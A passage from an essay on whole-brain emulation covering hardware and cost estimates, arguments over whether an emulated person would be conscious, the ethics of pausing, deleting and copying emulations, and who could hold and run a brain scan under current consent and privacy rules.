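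With that saving and some use of 16-bit numbers, the arithmetic would need roughly 5,000 to 20,000 chips, and the memory traffic would become manageable. Storing the state would still be a problem. Long-term plasticity requires extra values for each synapse, which roughly doubles the total to 5 petabytes. Using shorter numbers reduces this to between 3 and 5 petabytes.

A working range for one emulated person at human speed is therefore 10,000 to 40,000 H100-equivalents, with 20,000 in the middle. The middle value is optimistic. Storing the full state of three to five petabytes would take 37,500 to 62,500 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Twenty thousand chips hold only 1.6 petabytes, so about half the state or more would have to be discarded, most likely by deleting the weakest synapses. Many synapses are weak, and a brain may work almost as well without them. But nobody has shown that a detailed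 brain model still works after so many deletions, and some of the deleted synapses might hold part of a memory, such as the person's wedding.

### Speed, cost and power

Renting 20,000 H100s at $2 each per hour costs $40,000 an hour, or about $350 million a year. Renting 37,500 costs $75,000 an hour. Encrypting the calculation so that the machine's owner could not read it would raise the cost.

Spending more money would speed up the emulation only a little. All the chips have to finish each 0.1-millisecond step of simulated time before any can begin the next. At five times human speed, each step must take no more than 20 microseconds. With 20,000 chips, each holds about 4.3 million neurons, and calculating their voltages takes about 11 microseconds if the chip runs at its theoretical peak. That leaves 9 microseconds for everything else. At ten times human speed, the limit is 10 microseconds,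 so the voltages alone would take too long. More chips would shorten the calculations but not the time messages take to travel between chips, and at a hundred times human speed a single round trip could use up the entire step. A machine of this design therefore couldn't provide the 200-day weekend described in the first section, though a much smaller model might.

Even five times is an upper limit. If the chips ran at 2 percent of their peak, as the best part of the Fudan run did, the voltage update would take more than half a millisecond and the woman would live at less than a fifth of normal speed. A simulation with detailed neurons should reach a higher percentage, since it needs more arithmetic for each byte fetched, but how much higher won't be known until someone builds one.

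The Fudan run is still a useful check. It simulated point neurons with 47.8 trillion synapses in one-millisecond steps, using 14,012 GPUs with a total of 224 terabytes of memory. Simulating one second took 65 seconds when the neurons fired about seven times a second on average, and 118.8 seconds when they fired thirty times a second. The usual figure of 1/120th of real time is therefore its slowest result, at a firing rate well above what is typical of the cortex. Even so, the run was far slower than a human brain, although its model was far simpler than the five-compartment one and it used a comparable number of (weaker) chips.

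Larger runs have followed, at least by number of synapses. Tangermann, in *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer*, reports that a team at Germany's Jülich Research Centre showed that the JUPITER supercomputer could run a network of 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections, matching the human cerebral cortex in size. *CerebroSim* (2026) describes a simulator for the LineShine supercomputer, also with 100 trillion synapses. Thomas Nowotny of the University of Sussex told New Scientist that researchers can make simulations the size of a brain, but "we can't make simulations of the brain".

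The emulation would also use a lot of electricity, which an inspector could look for. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 20,000 of them would draw up to 14 megawatts before cooling, about as much as ten thousand American homes.

A fly's brain has about 54.5 million synapses, which at 16 bytes each take up less than a gigabyte, so the whole model fits easily on one GPU. A mouse has about 0.1 percent as many synapses as a human, according to the 2008 roadmap. Scaling down the human figures gives a state of 1.6 to 5 terabytes for the five-compartment model and 1 to 2 terabytes for a slightly leaner one. An eight-chip H100 server has only 640 gigabytes of memory, but some newer eight-chip servers have more than 1.5 terabytes, enough for the leaner model.

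A more detailed simulation needs far more hardware. In 2025, a team including the Allen Institute simulated a mouse cortex on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It's Wildly Realistic* describes a model with nearly ten million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 connected regions. According to *CerebroSim*, the simulation used 145,728 of Fugaku's nodes. So a mouse might need one server or most of a supercomputer, depending on how much of the biology matters. If the simpler level of detail is enough, people will be able to run emulated mice at home decades before they can run emulated humans.

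### When one person would fit on a private machine

A company that owns 100,000 H100s already has private hardware big enough for about five emulations at the middle estimate, or two at 37,500 chips each. The man in the spare room will have to wait. If the number of chips he can afford stays the same and each new generation does more, the wait is

years = doubling time × log₂(chips needed / chips owned)

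Suppose he can afford one server with eight chips. Going from 20,000 chips to 8 is a factor of 2,500, or 11.3 doublings. If the capacity he can buy doubles every two years, he waits about 23 years, and if it doubles every four, about 45. The uncertainty over the number of chips matters much less than the uncertainty over the doubling time. Starting from 37,500 chips adds less than one doubling, for a wait of about 24 or 49 years.

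The right doubling time depends on which part of the machine reaches its limit first. Zanichelli and colleagues report that every two years, peak processing grows by a factor of 3, memory bandwidth by 1.6, and the links between chips by 1.4. The comparison between the Earth Simulator and El Capitan gives a rate for memory capacity.

| What has to improve | Doubling time (years) | Wait from 20,000 chips to 8 (years) |
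|---|---|---|
| Peak processing | 1.3 | 14 |
| Memory capacity | 2.2 | 25 |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.0 | 33 |
| Links between chips | 4.1 | 47 |

Memory capacity is the first constraint, because the model has to fit in memory to run. Bandwidth then limits how fast it runs. The links should matter less once everything is inside one machine. Memory and bandwidth together suggest a wait of 25 to 33 years, but all four rates track the best hardware available rather than performance per dollar. Supercomputers have grown partly because governments spent more on them, so memory per dollar has probably improved more slowly than the table implies. I would treat 25 years as the early end of the range for an uncompressed emulation.

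Schons expects a human brain to run on a computer within the next few decades, so once someone has a scan file worth stealing, home computers that can run it might soon follow.

An operator could use cheaper storage by keeping the emulation's state on ordinary drives and reading each piece when a spike needs it, but the emulation would run much more slowly. If neurons fire once a second on average, even an event-driven model has to move about 11 petabytes for each second of brain activity. With drives that deliver 10 gigabytes a second, one subjective second would take nearly two weeks. The emulated person might suffer during that second, but would take weeks to finish a sentence.

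In 2005 the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich simulated a brain-sized network of 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁵ synapses on a cluster of 27 processors, according to the 2008 roadmap. One second of activity took 50 days to simulate. He managed it by having the program generate the connections afresh whenever it needed them instead of storing them. That works for a network with made-up wiring, but the woman's wiring came from her life and has to be stored.

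Specialised hardware might shorten the wait. Intel's Hala Point, at Sandia National Laboratories, is a *neuromorphic* system, built from chips that process spikes directly. It supports 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. Matching the number of neurons in a human brain would take about 75 such systems, but matching the number of synapses would take more than 1,300, so synapses are again the limiting factor.

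### Compression

All of this assumes the computer has to track every synapse. If a much smaller model could do the same job, the wait might almost disappear.

In Coefficient Giving's *brain computation report*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated how much computing power would be enough to match what a human brain can do. He consulted more than 30 experts and considered four methods. One adds up the operations needed to model the brain's mechanisms in just enough detail to perform its tasks. Another starts with the computing power used by existing programs that roughly match the function of one part of the brain, then scales it up to the whole brain. His central estimate was 10¹⁵ operations a second, which fifteen H100s could supply. This is about 14,000 times less than the five-compartment model requires.

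| Assumption | H100-equivalents | Wait at a two-year doubling | Wait at a four-year doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full state, 3 petabytes | 37,500 | 24 years | 49 years |
| About half the state, 1.6 petabytes | 20,000 | 23 years | 45 years |
| One byte per synapse | about 2,100 | 16 years | 32 years |
| Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ operations a second | 15 | 2 years | 4 years |

The last row can easily mislead, because Carlsmith was estimating what it takes to perform the tasks a brain performs, not to reproduce one particular woman. Any sufficiently capable program might perform those tasks. Fifteen H100s have 1.2 terabytes of memory, or about one bit for every 18 of her synapses. A model that small can't contain her connectome. It might be a very good simulation of her, but it would not meet the minimum criteria for an emulation.

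It is unclear how much of a person would need to be stored. The 2008 roadmap collects several estimates. Some theories of memory networks put the capacity of a synapse at just under one bit, while arguments from the geometry of neurons suggest three to five. The psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated from memory experiments that people learn about two bits a second while awake, or about 1.5 billion bits (less than 200 megabytes) over a lifetime. If he was roughly right, a company might one day sell a general model of a human brain along with a small personal file for each customer. But what people can recall in an experiment is a small part of what makes them who they are, and nobody knows how to separate a person's memories from the wiring that holds them.

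The most obvious way to make a smaller model is *distillation*, in which engineers train a compact neural network to copy the behaviour of a large one. They would have far more training data if they could record the activity inside each region of the emulated brain, rather than only her words and movements. Copying her behaviour over the next few seconds might be fairly cheap, but copying how her beliefs and attachments change over years is harder, because the training data would have to include years of her life, each costing about $350 million to emulate at human speed.

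So somebody with a very large machine would probably have to run the full emulation first, and for a long time. Once the compact version existed, the man in the spare room would need only a copy of the file and a couple of servers, without paying for any of that earlier work. By the roadmap's figures, a convincing virtual world for all her senses would take several hundred trillion operations a second, or about five more H100s, though he could save that money by giving her an empty room.

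## Whether an emulated person would be conscious, and what would be owed to it

An emulation of a person would say it was conscious if asked, but this would not settle whether it was. A model that reproduces the outputs of a person's brain also reproduces what that person would say about themselves, whether or not the model feels anything. The answer depends on what produces experience in a living brain, and whether a computer running a model of that brain would have it too.

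### The case for consciousness

*Functionalism* is the view that a mental state is defined by its causes and effects. On this view, pain is the state that bodily damage causes and that makes a person wince, want it to stop and avoid the cause next time. If functionalism is right, it doesn't matter what a mind is made of, and a faithful enough emulation would feel pain because it would have a state with the same causes and effects.

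The philosopher David Chalmers has an argument meant to persuade people who don't start out as functionalists. (He is not a standard one himself, since he thinks consciousness is something over and above the physical facts.) He set it out in a 1995 paper, "Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia", and it runs roughly as follows:

1. Replace one of a conscious woman's neurons with a tiny device that responds to every input exactly as the neuron would have.
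2. Her other neurons receive the same signals as before, so she behaves as before and describes her experience in the same words.
3. Carry on until every neuron is a device. Her behaviour never changes.
4. Suppose she now feels nothing. Her experience must have either vanished at one particular replacement or faded over many.
5. If it vanished, one neuron among 86 billion made the difference between a full mental life and none, which would be very strange.
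6. If it faded, there was a stage at which she saw a dull pink and sincerely reported bright red. She was attentive and rational, and she was wrong about nearly everything she felt.
7. Neither story is believable, so she most likely still feels what she felt at the start.

The argument makes its conclusion plausible but doesn't prove it, because people can be badly wrong about their own experience. Patients with Anton's syndrome, for example, are blind but insist that they can see. The usual reply is that brain damage disrupts these patients' judgement, whereas every signal in the woman's brain arrives on time.

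Moving from devices in a skull to a computer is a further step, because on the hardware described in the last section no separate object corresponds to a neuron. Each chip holds about four million neurons as numbers in memory and updates them together. Chalmers accepts this step too, arguing that one device could take over the work of two neurons, then four, until a single computer did the work of them all, without changing her behaviour.

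The argument gives much less reason to think that the compact model the man might eventually run would be conscious. Chalmers's devices preserve the function of each neuron, while a network trained to copy the woman's behaviour may have nothing that corresponds to her neurons. Anyone who thinks that only inputs and outputs matter would count the network as conscious, but other functionalists would want to know how it works internally.

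### The case against

John Searle's best-known objection, from 1980, is the Chinese room. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without understanding any of it. Searle also considered a version closer to emulation, in which the man opens and closes valves in a network of water pipes that matches the synapses of a Chinese speaker's brain. He thought there would still be no understanding, just as a computer model of a storm makes nobody wet, because the pipes copy the pattern of the brain's firing but lack its power to cause a mind.

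One reply to the objection that a simulated storm makes nothing wet is that simulating some things does produce the real thing. A commenter on LessWrong's *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness* points out that a simulated calculator really does add and multiply. The dispute is then over whether a mind is more like a storm or arithmetic. The weakest part of Searle's position is that he never identified which causal powers of brain tissue are necessary.

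Searle objected to the replacement argument because he denied that behaviour is a reliable guide to experience. In a 1992 book, he imagined a patient whose experience shrinks as silicon replaces his brain tissue, while his mouth keeps reporting that he sees perfectly well. Searle was willing to accept this fading, which Chalmers found unbelievable.

His objection also bears on the definition of an emulation as a model that carries out the brain's own causal processes. *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain*, a paper in the philosophy of science, holds that a simulation shares only a mathematical structure with its target, whereas a duplicate has the target's relevant measurable properties and causal processes. For example, a real neuron has a voltage across its membrane, which the emulation represents as a number. By that standard, the woman's emulation is a simulation, however detailed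 it is.

According to integrated information theory, whether an emulated person would be conscious depends on the hardware. The theory treats consciousness as a property of physical systems whose parts affect one another so that the whole does more than the parts could separately, and it offers a measure of this called Φ (phi). The neuroscientists Giulio Tononi, who devised the theory, and Christof Koch wrote in *Consciousness* (2014) that digital computers running faithful simulations of the human brain "would experience next to nothing". *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) explains that a computer, considered as a physical object, probably doesn't form one causal whole but breaks up into many small parts, whatever software is running.

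But the theory does not require living tissue. The same paper holds that a silicon brain with a causal structure very similar to a natural one would be conscious in the way people are. Supporters can therefore accept Chalmers's devices, as long as each is a separate physical thing with the right connections. They deny that the woman would stay conscious as those devices merged into a shared processor. If they are right, the same scan file would produce a conscious person on one machine but not on another, so an inspector would need to examine the chips.

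*Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) calls this a particularly strong form of anti-functionalism, since it rules out consciousness on a conventional computer even for a flawless simulation. The theory also implies that a large enough grid of simple logic gates would have a higher Φ than a human brain, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out in 2014 and Tononi accepted. The theory would need very strong support to justify attributing a rich mental life to the grid and almost none to a working model of the woman, and it doesn't yet have that support.

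The neuroscientist Anil Seth makes the most recent of the three objections in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025). He challenges the assumption that computation is enough for consciousness and argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. According to the podcast summary in Alex O'Connor's *Why AI Will Never Be Conscious*, some neurons interact specifically with metabolism, so a complete brain simulation would have to include metabolism too.

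This threatens the first step of the replacement argument, because a chip that passes on the right signals isn't doing everything a neuron does. A functionalist can answer that the device should also reproduce the metabolic effects. In Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates, modelling metabolism takes ten million times as much processing as modelling spikes, so running the emulation on the man's home computer would be a very long way off. And if consciousness requires a living thing, no amount of processing would be enough.

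People replying to Seth mostly ask why life should be special. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, considers Seth's view indispensable to a balanced science of AI consciousness, but argues that most of the properties Seth explores might not be unique to living systems. *Diverse Intelligence* goes further, citing hybrids of evolved and engineered material and unexpected abilities in very simple systems as reasons to doubt that anyone can set convincing limits on what consciousness can be made of. Seth thinks artificial consciousness becomes more plausible as AI becomes more brain-like or life-like. An emulation would be about as brain-like as software can get, so even on his view it has some chance of being conscious.

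Experiments that compare behaviour cannot decide between these positions, because under all of them an emulation could behave exactly like the woman. The replacement argument seems stronger than its critics allow, because each of them has to accept that a clear-headed person could lose her whole inner life without noticing. But the argument depends on intuitions about a case nobody has observed. Anyone proposing to run a human emulation should take seriously the possibility that it would be conscious.

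### What philosophers and the public think

*Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports a survey from late 2020, completed by 1,785 of the 7,685 philosophers invited (23 percent). One question was "Mind uploading (brain replaced by digital emulation): survival or death?" The percentages cover everyone who accepted or leaned towards an answer.

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
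| Mind uploading | death 54.2%, survival 27.5%, other 18.4% |
| Teletransporter that rebuilds a person from new matter | death 40.1%, survival 35.2%, other 24.8% |
| Theory of consciousness | functionalism 33.0%, dualism 22.0%, identity theory 13.3%, panpsychism 7.5%, eliminativism 4.5%, other 22.7% |
| Does the Chinese room understand? | no 67.1%, yes 17.8%, other 14.9% |
| Are some future AI systems conscious? | yes 39.2%, no 26.8% |

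About a thousand people answered the uploading question. The survey assigned it to a random sixth of respondents, about 300, and most of the other answers came from people who had volunteered for extra questions.

The 54 percent who chose "death" for uploading were answering a question about survival, and the survey had no question about whether an emulation would feel anything. A teletransporter produces a living human being, whom almost everyone would consider conscious, yet 40 percent still called that procedure death. Many of those who chose "death" for uploading may likewise think the emulation would be conscious but would be somebody else.

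The best evidence on public attitudes comes from the Sentience Institute, an American research group. For *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (2022), Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis asked a nationally representative sample of 1,232 US adults in late 2021 how much moral concern they had for different kinds of AI. On a scale from 1 to 5, "exact digital copies of human brains" averaged 3.33 and video game characters 2.46. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024) reports that the average for brain copies rose to 3.43 in 2023, the highest of the types listed but still only a little above the middle of the scale.

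In a 2021 survey, 82 percent of respondents with an opinion agreed that sentient AIs should be protected from people who would intentionally inflict mental or physical pain on them, but only 37 percent supported giving them legal rights. The questions were about AIs assumed to be sentient, so the results don't show how many people would believe that the woman's emulation was sentient.

People who sympathize with digital copies may still oppose making them. Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis (2023), in *Public Opinion on AI Safety*, found general opposition when they asked another 1,099 US adults whether they supported people using future technology "to upload their minds into computers". Survey results also depend on who is sampled. In late 2024 the institute gave its survey both to a representative sample and to users of Prolific, a website where many academics recruit participants. The Prolific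 users showed less moral concern for AI (2.51 against 2.94), and demographic differences explained little of the gap (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026, *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*).

### Acting under uncertainty

In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) proposed that, until the theory is settled, people should assume that an emulated system could have the same mental properties as the original and treat it accordingly. He applied this rule first to animals, since animal emulations will come first. If an experiment would be too painful to perform on a living mouse, it may be too painful for an emulated one. According to the summary of his talk in IEET's *How much should we care for virtual mice?* (2015), we cannot know whether the virtual mouse suffers, so we should "rather be safe than sorry".

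The rule is fairly mild for emulated mice. Laboratories may already hurt and kill real mice if they can justify it, so they could do the same to emulated mice within the same limits. Emulation also makes some precautions easier. A researcher can silence the model's pain pathways without the side effects of a drug, unless the experiment is about pain. Most countries' rules on animal research don't protect worms or flies, so the existing models of those animals would gain no protection.

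The obvious objection is that the rule forbids too much. If it covered every model of roughly the right size, the Fudan team ended a human life when it switched off its 86 billion simplified neurons, which nobody believes. Limiting the rule to faithful emulations avoids that result, but someone must then decide how faithful an emulation has to be. Neuron counts can't settle that, since CyberChild, a model that has worried Sandberg, had only 21 neurons in each brain region but connected many regions into a fairly complex network.

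The rule is much stricter for humans, because researchers must get their consent and let them withdraw. A team developing the first human emulation would start a faulty version, alter it, and start it again, perhaps thousands of times. If each version is a person, the team would be performing experimental brain surgery on people who never agreed to it. Taken literally, the rule would stop nearly all of this work. Some people would welcome that, and the same worry is part of the case for a moratorium.

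A softer version of Sandberg's rule would scale protection to the probability of suffering. This helps less than it seems, because tests are easy to repeat on a computer. A laboratory that gives its mouse model a 1 percent chance of feeling pain and runs a painful test 10,000 times should expect as much suffering as the test would cause in 100 living mice. Instead of a permanent ban, the rule works better as a starting assumption, one that a team can relax for a particular model if it has evidence.

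### Pausing

From here on, we assume that the woman's emulation is conscious. Every such emulation already stops and starts thousands of times a second, between time steps. She can't feel those gaps, and she couldn't feel a gap of ten years either. She would experience the moment after a pause as immediately following the moment before it.

Pausing an emulated person can harm her even if she experiences no time passing. Her husband might grow old and die during the pause. She loses any say over what happens to her in the meantime, and she depends on somebody to restart her. The nearest familiar case is a general anaesthetic. Doctors need permission to give one, and they do something much worse if they never let the patient wake up. A short pause is harmless if she has agreed to it, but a long one without her consent takes away the people and the world she knew.

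Running an emulation slowly does similar harm. Gizmodo asks whether a human emulation would have a right to live in real time. An emulated woman running at a fifth of normal speed would miss most of a conversation with her husband and most of his remaining life.

If an emulated person is in pain, pausing her is a kindness because it stops the pain and destroys nothing. Someone who finds a suffering instance and doesn't know what to do should therefore first save its state and pause it, provided nobody else can restart it.

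### Deleting and resetting

Sandberg, quoted in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, says that death is usually bad because it may involve suffering and because it irreversibly ends both experience and identity. With emulations, one of these harms can occur without the others. If the host destroys an instance and restarts it from yesterday's backup, the emulated person loses a day of memories. Sandberg calls such losses "partial deaths".

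How bad it is to delete one of two copies depends mostly on how far they have diverged. At the moment of copying, both have the same memories, plans and attachments, and deleting either leaves all of these intact in the other. After an hour, deleting one destroys about as much as a sedative that prevents someone from remembering an hour. After ten years, the copies may have different friends and want different things, and deleting one looks like killing. There is no natural point in between at which deletion becomes killing, so a law would have to choose one.

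Theories of personal identity differ most about the early cases. In the PhilPapers survey, 43.7 percent of respondents favoured the psychological view, on which a person continues through her memories and character, so the woman survives in the remaining copy. Another 14.9 percent thought that identity involves a further fact beyond body and psychology, in which case deleting even a new copy might end somebody's existence. The host can recognise one of the harms without resolving this, because a copy that learns it has been chosen for deletion will be frightened, and telling it that an identical copy is still running may not help.

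Consent given before copying may not justify deleting the copy. A woman might agree that her company may make a copy of her for an afternoon's work and delete it in the evening. The copy would remember agreeing, but by evening it may have changed its mind, and it is the one that would be deleted. People can withdraw consent to surgery at any time before the anaesthetic, and there seems to be no good reason to deny the copy the same right.

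The cost of running an emulated person is a poor excuse for deleting them. No host could promise to pay $40,000 an hour forever to keep the woman running, but storing her costs far less, so a host who can't afford to run her can nearly always afford to pause her and save her state. Anyone who starts an instance should therefore expect to owe it at least storage.

Resetting an emulated woman deletes her current state and restarts her from an earlier one. If she is restored to a point before an ordeal, somebody still went through it, though the reset can look like a remedy because she has no memory of it. Someone who resets her every evening also denies her any life longer than a day.

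### Whether duplicate suffering counts twice

Two copies of an emulation that start in the same state on deterministic computers and receive the same inputs will go through the same sequence of states. If both are in agony, does that count as two experiences of agony or one?

Bostrom argues that two brains in identical states have two separate experiences rather than a single shared one. Otherwise, he points out, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain, so there would be no objection to it on those grounds. Torturing someone would also add no pain if an exact copy of the resulting brain state existed elsewhere. If the universe is infinite, as he thinks quite likely, every possible human brain state probably does exist somewhere, so nobody could ever add any pain. A critic could reply that torture would be wrong even if it added no pain. That would preserve the moral judgment, but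 it would still leave the odd claim that whether hurting someone adds pain depends on whether a matching brain state exists elsewhere in the universe.

He then asks when one mind becomes two. He imagines a computer made of copper wires that is running a conscious program. Someone slides a sheet of insulation lengthwise through every wire and component, then pulls the two halves apart. There are now two computers and, on his view, two streams of experience. Pulling apart halves that are already insulated can't create the second stream, so it must begin when the insulation is added. Before then, if the upper half of a wire had been blocked, current would have flowed through the lower half instead. Afterwards, each half would run independently of the other.

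This gives a usable answer for real hardware. Suppose a data centre performs every calculation twice and merges the results every tenth of a millisecond. The two calculations are never independent for long enough to support separate experiences, so there is one sufferer. If the host instead runs a second, unconnected machine as a live backup, there are two sufferers, even though their thoughts never differ. Bostrom argues that cases in between can involve a fractional number of experiences, for instance when only part of the circuitry runs separately. In practice, any difference in input would soon make the copies diverge, and almost everyone would then agree that there were two victims.

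### Emulations that go wrong

The first human emulations to suffer may not be recognisable as any particular person. Earlier sections described faults that could make a model differ from the woman, such as synapses deleted to save memory and wrong rules for how the remaining ones change. An emulation with such faults might not know her name or recognise her husband, but it could still be in pain. Its claim to protection would rest on that pain and wouldn't require it to know who it is, much as a baby's claim doesn't.

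Freezing an emulation's synapses would be cruel because it could not form lasting memories. If it were distressed, its host could explain where it was and calm it down, but would have to do so again every few minutes for as long as the run lasted. Other faults could cut off an emulation's outputs while leaving its distress intact, and its host could mistake it for a failed run. Sandberg told Gizmodo that emulations might have "existences not worth experiencing" or be unable to express their wishes.

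Unlike doctors treating an unresponsive patient, researchers could read the activity of every neuron in the model. They could compare this activity with recordings of people in pain and program the model to pause when the patterns matched. The check would miss forms of distress that no living brain produces, which a badly damaged model might well have.

Deleting a damaged emulation could be merciful if it faced only pain. Storing it would stop the pain just as well and leave open the chance of repair, although extensive repair might amount to replacing it with someone else. The woman could leave instructions before her death, for example that the company should pause any version of her that wakes up confused and terrified. It isn't clear that she has the authority to decide for a being that may not be her. Families of people with advanced dementia face a similar problem when they read an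 old living will. Her wishes would still be a better guide than the company's convenience, though the man with the stolen copy would probably never see them.

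## Who could hold a brain scan and run it

A preserved brain can only be in one place, so whoever has it can keep it from everyone else. Once it is scanned, the file can be copied any number of times, and nobody who holds a copy can prove that there are no others. The woman in the example could rule out ever being run against her will by having her brain destroyed before the scan, but destroying the company's file afterward might achieve nothing, because other copies could exist.

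| Holder | What they have | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| Preservation company | the preserved brain | store it, send it for scanning, give it up or cremate it |
| Scanning facility | the images, then the scan file | keep a copy after delivering the file |
| Data store | the scan file and its backups | copy it, lose it or hand it over |
| Cloud provider | the machines that run an instance | stop the instance or, without special protection, read its state |
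| Employer | a right to the instance's work | decide how many copies work, and for how long |
| Heirs | perhaps a claim against the company | press for her revival or try to prevent it |
| State | the power to seize or demand any of these | take a copy and forbid the company to mention it |
| Thief | a copy nobody knows about | run it or sell it |
| Private buyer | a copy and a machine | run it unseen |

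One organisation can fill several of these roles. In 2018, MIT Technology Review's *A startup is pitching a mind-uploading service that is 100 percent fatal* described a trial in which Nectome, an American brain-preservation start-up, preserved the brain of a woman who had been dead for a couple of hours. The company was having the brain cut into very thin sheets and imaged with an electron microscope, rather than storing it indefinitely. Nobody could start an emulation from those images, but one company controlled both the preservation and the scanning.

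Custody of a scan can also change without anyone breaking a promise. When the genetic-testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025, a court approved the sale of its assets, including the DNA data of about 15 million customers, to a non-profit led by the company's co-founder. The non-profit promised to keep the existing privacy policy, but customers had little say in who bought their data. If a preservation company went bankrupt, its scan files could be sold the same way.

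### What preservation companies promise

About half a dozen companies now offer to preserve brains or whole bodies, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Afterlife*. The Cryonics Institute in Michigan has more than 250 people in storage.

Nectome has given the most thought to emulation. In *Less Dead* (Song, 2026), its founder describes a preservation service that opened for advance sales in March 2026. Clients must be terminally ill. They travel to Oregon and die under the state's assisted-dying law, because the procedure has to start within twelve minutes of death. Nectome then fixes the tissue chemically and stores the whole body at −32°C. The planned launch price is $250,000.

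The company asks each client what it should do if it is about to lose custody of the body, for example after a change of government. It can cremate the body or try to keep it preserved, even though someone else will control what happens to it. The company also asks which methods of revival the client accepts. A client could refuse destructive uploading, allow it only after a hundred years without an alternative, or allow it once 1,000 people have been through it and liked it.

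The custody question is more useful, because a later holder can ignore any instruction except cremation. A restriction on uploading would work only while whoever holds the body intends to respect it. If Nectome were closing and had no money left, it would finish by moving the clients who wanted preservation at any cost into permafrost and cremating the rest. Anyone who later dug up a body from the permafrost would have made no promise to that person to respect the restriction.

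All of this was still a plan in March, when Nectome had preserved no clients and the non-profit meant to look after them had not been set up. *Afterlife*, which was online by August, calls preservation a service that Nectome "still does not provide". Nectome's chief scientist, Borys Wróbel, says in an article reposted by Prisco (2026), *Huge leap for brain preservation*, that clients "would need to donate their brain and body for scientific research". This legal form matters because a customer can sue over a service that goes wrong, whereas a donor has given the body away, and somebody else would have to enforce any conditions on the gift after the donor's death.

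Alcor, an Arizona non-profit that has stored frozen bodies and heads for decades, takes much wider powers. Its *Cryopreservation Membership Agreement* gives it "absolute, unencumbered rights" to a member's remains at legal death. Alcor promises its best efforts to revive the member once it judges in good faith that it can do so satisfactorily and that revival is economically practical. Neither the agreement nor the choices in the *Cryopreservation Membership Agreement Addendum* mention scanning, emulation or copies. The choices cover matters such as whether to preserve the whole body or only the head, and whom to contact if Alcor can't continue. Separate general terms override the agreement, and Alcor can amend them at its sole discretion.

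Alcor's duty to keep a member preserved ends when "revival is achieved", and Alcor decides when that has happened. If Alcor counted an emulation as revival, a single running instance could end Alcor's duty to preserve the original brain. The agreement gives rights only to Alcor, the member and their successors. An instance could enforce it only by persuading a court that it was the member, and if there were ten instances, the court would have to decide whether all ten were the member.

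Sparks Brain Preservation, in Salem, Oregon, uses a method closer to Nectome's. According to the Cryonics Society, Jordan Sparks aims to preserve the brain's fine structure rather than living tissue. This approach suits scanning better than biological revival, so clients there have even more reason to leave instructions about emulation.

### Whose consent counts

Someone other than the donor may sign the consent form when a brain is donated to research. Harvard Brain Tissue Resource Center's *Instructions* call for the signature of the legal next of kin or a legal representative. In Georgia, only the next of kin can authorise a tissue donation at the time of death, according to Emory University (2024). Most brains donated this way are probably too damaged to emulate, given Nectome's twelve-minute limit, but the practice shows how a husband could consent to something his wife had never considered.

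Open Brain Consent's *Ultimate consent form*, a template for brain-imaging studies, recommends a broad-consent version that lets researchers put the data in a public database for future projects on any topic. This is reasonable for MRI scans, which can't show individual neurons. But if a team used the same wording for a synapse-level scan of a whole brain and published the file, anyone with enough hardware could run an emulation of that person.

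Even if the woman consented in writing and with good advice, her instances, not she, will experience what follows. Each of them will remember having agreed. An instance that changes its mind can withdraw only for itself, because the host can stop it and start another from the same file. The new instance will start with the woman's state of mind at the time of the scan, when she was still willing.

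A host can obtain consent that means very little by asking fresh instances of the same scan until one agrees. Suppose an instance would agree to some request one time in twenty, depending on how the host words it and what the instance has been told. The chance of at least one yes in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.95<sup>*n*</sup>, which passes 95 percent at 59 attempts. The host can then keep the instance that agreed and delete those that refused. The remaining instance's agreement may be sincere, but an outsider can't judge what it is worth without knowing how many times the host asked.

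Giving every instance a veto over the others would not solve the problem, because an instance who is miserable in a laboratory has no obvious right to end the life of another who lives happily with her husband, or to destroy her backup. A more limited rule would let each instance decide about itself and treat a serious complaint from one as a reason not to start any more until someone independent has investigated, but a private host could choose not to report the complaint.

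Another weakness is that nobody today can know what they are agreeing to. Nectome tries to address this with the option of waiting for 1,000 satisfied people, but some people would have to go first without that evidence. The reports would also come from instances whose hosts can edit them or leave out the ones who hated it.

Some potential customers think the risk is reason enough to refuse. A commenter on *Less Dead* asks whether even a 2 percent chance of a hostile AI or dictatorship reviving people to torture them would make death preferable. Nobody has a sound way to estimate that probability, or the chance of survival that a customer must weigh against it. Someone who fears revival by strangers more than permanent death should choose cremation as soon as custody is in doubt, and should also refuse the scan, because the company can't guarantee that every copy of the file will be deleted.

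### What the law protects

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation does not apply to the personal data of dead people (Recital 27). Member states may make their own rules, and Denmark, for example, extends protection for ten years after death. A company might keep a scan for a century, long after that protection ended. The woman's living husband might have a better claim than she does, because her brain holds private information about him, but he would have to show that someone could extract it from a map of synapses.

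Two American state laws have a different gap, because their definitions of neural data appear to exclude a scan of a preserved brain's structure. California amended its consumer privacy law in 2024 to cover neural data, which it defines as information generated by measuring the activity of a consumer's central or peripheral nervous system. Colorado's law of the same year also refers to activity. Both definitions cover brain waves recorded by a headset. A preserved brain has no activity to measure, though a scan of its structure could reveal far more than such a recording. Colorado also protects a broader class of biological data, which could include the structure of tissue, but only if someone uses or intends to use the data for identification. Both laws give rights to state residents, and neither provides for residents who have died.

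UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. Under it, governments should protect mental privacy and freedom of thought and make sure that people give informed consent, but it is not legally binding. Its safeguards are designed for people who can take off a device or refuse an implant, which the woman can't do.

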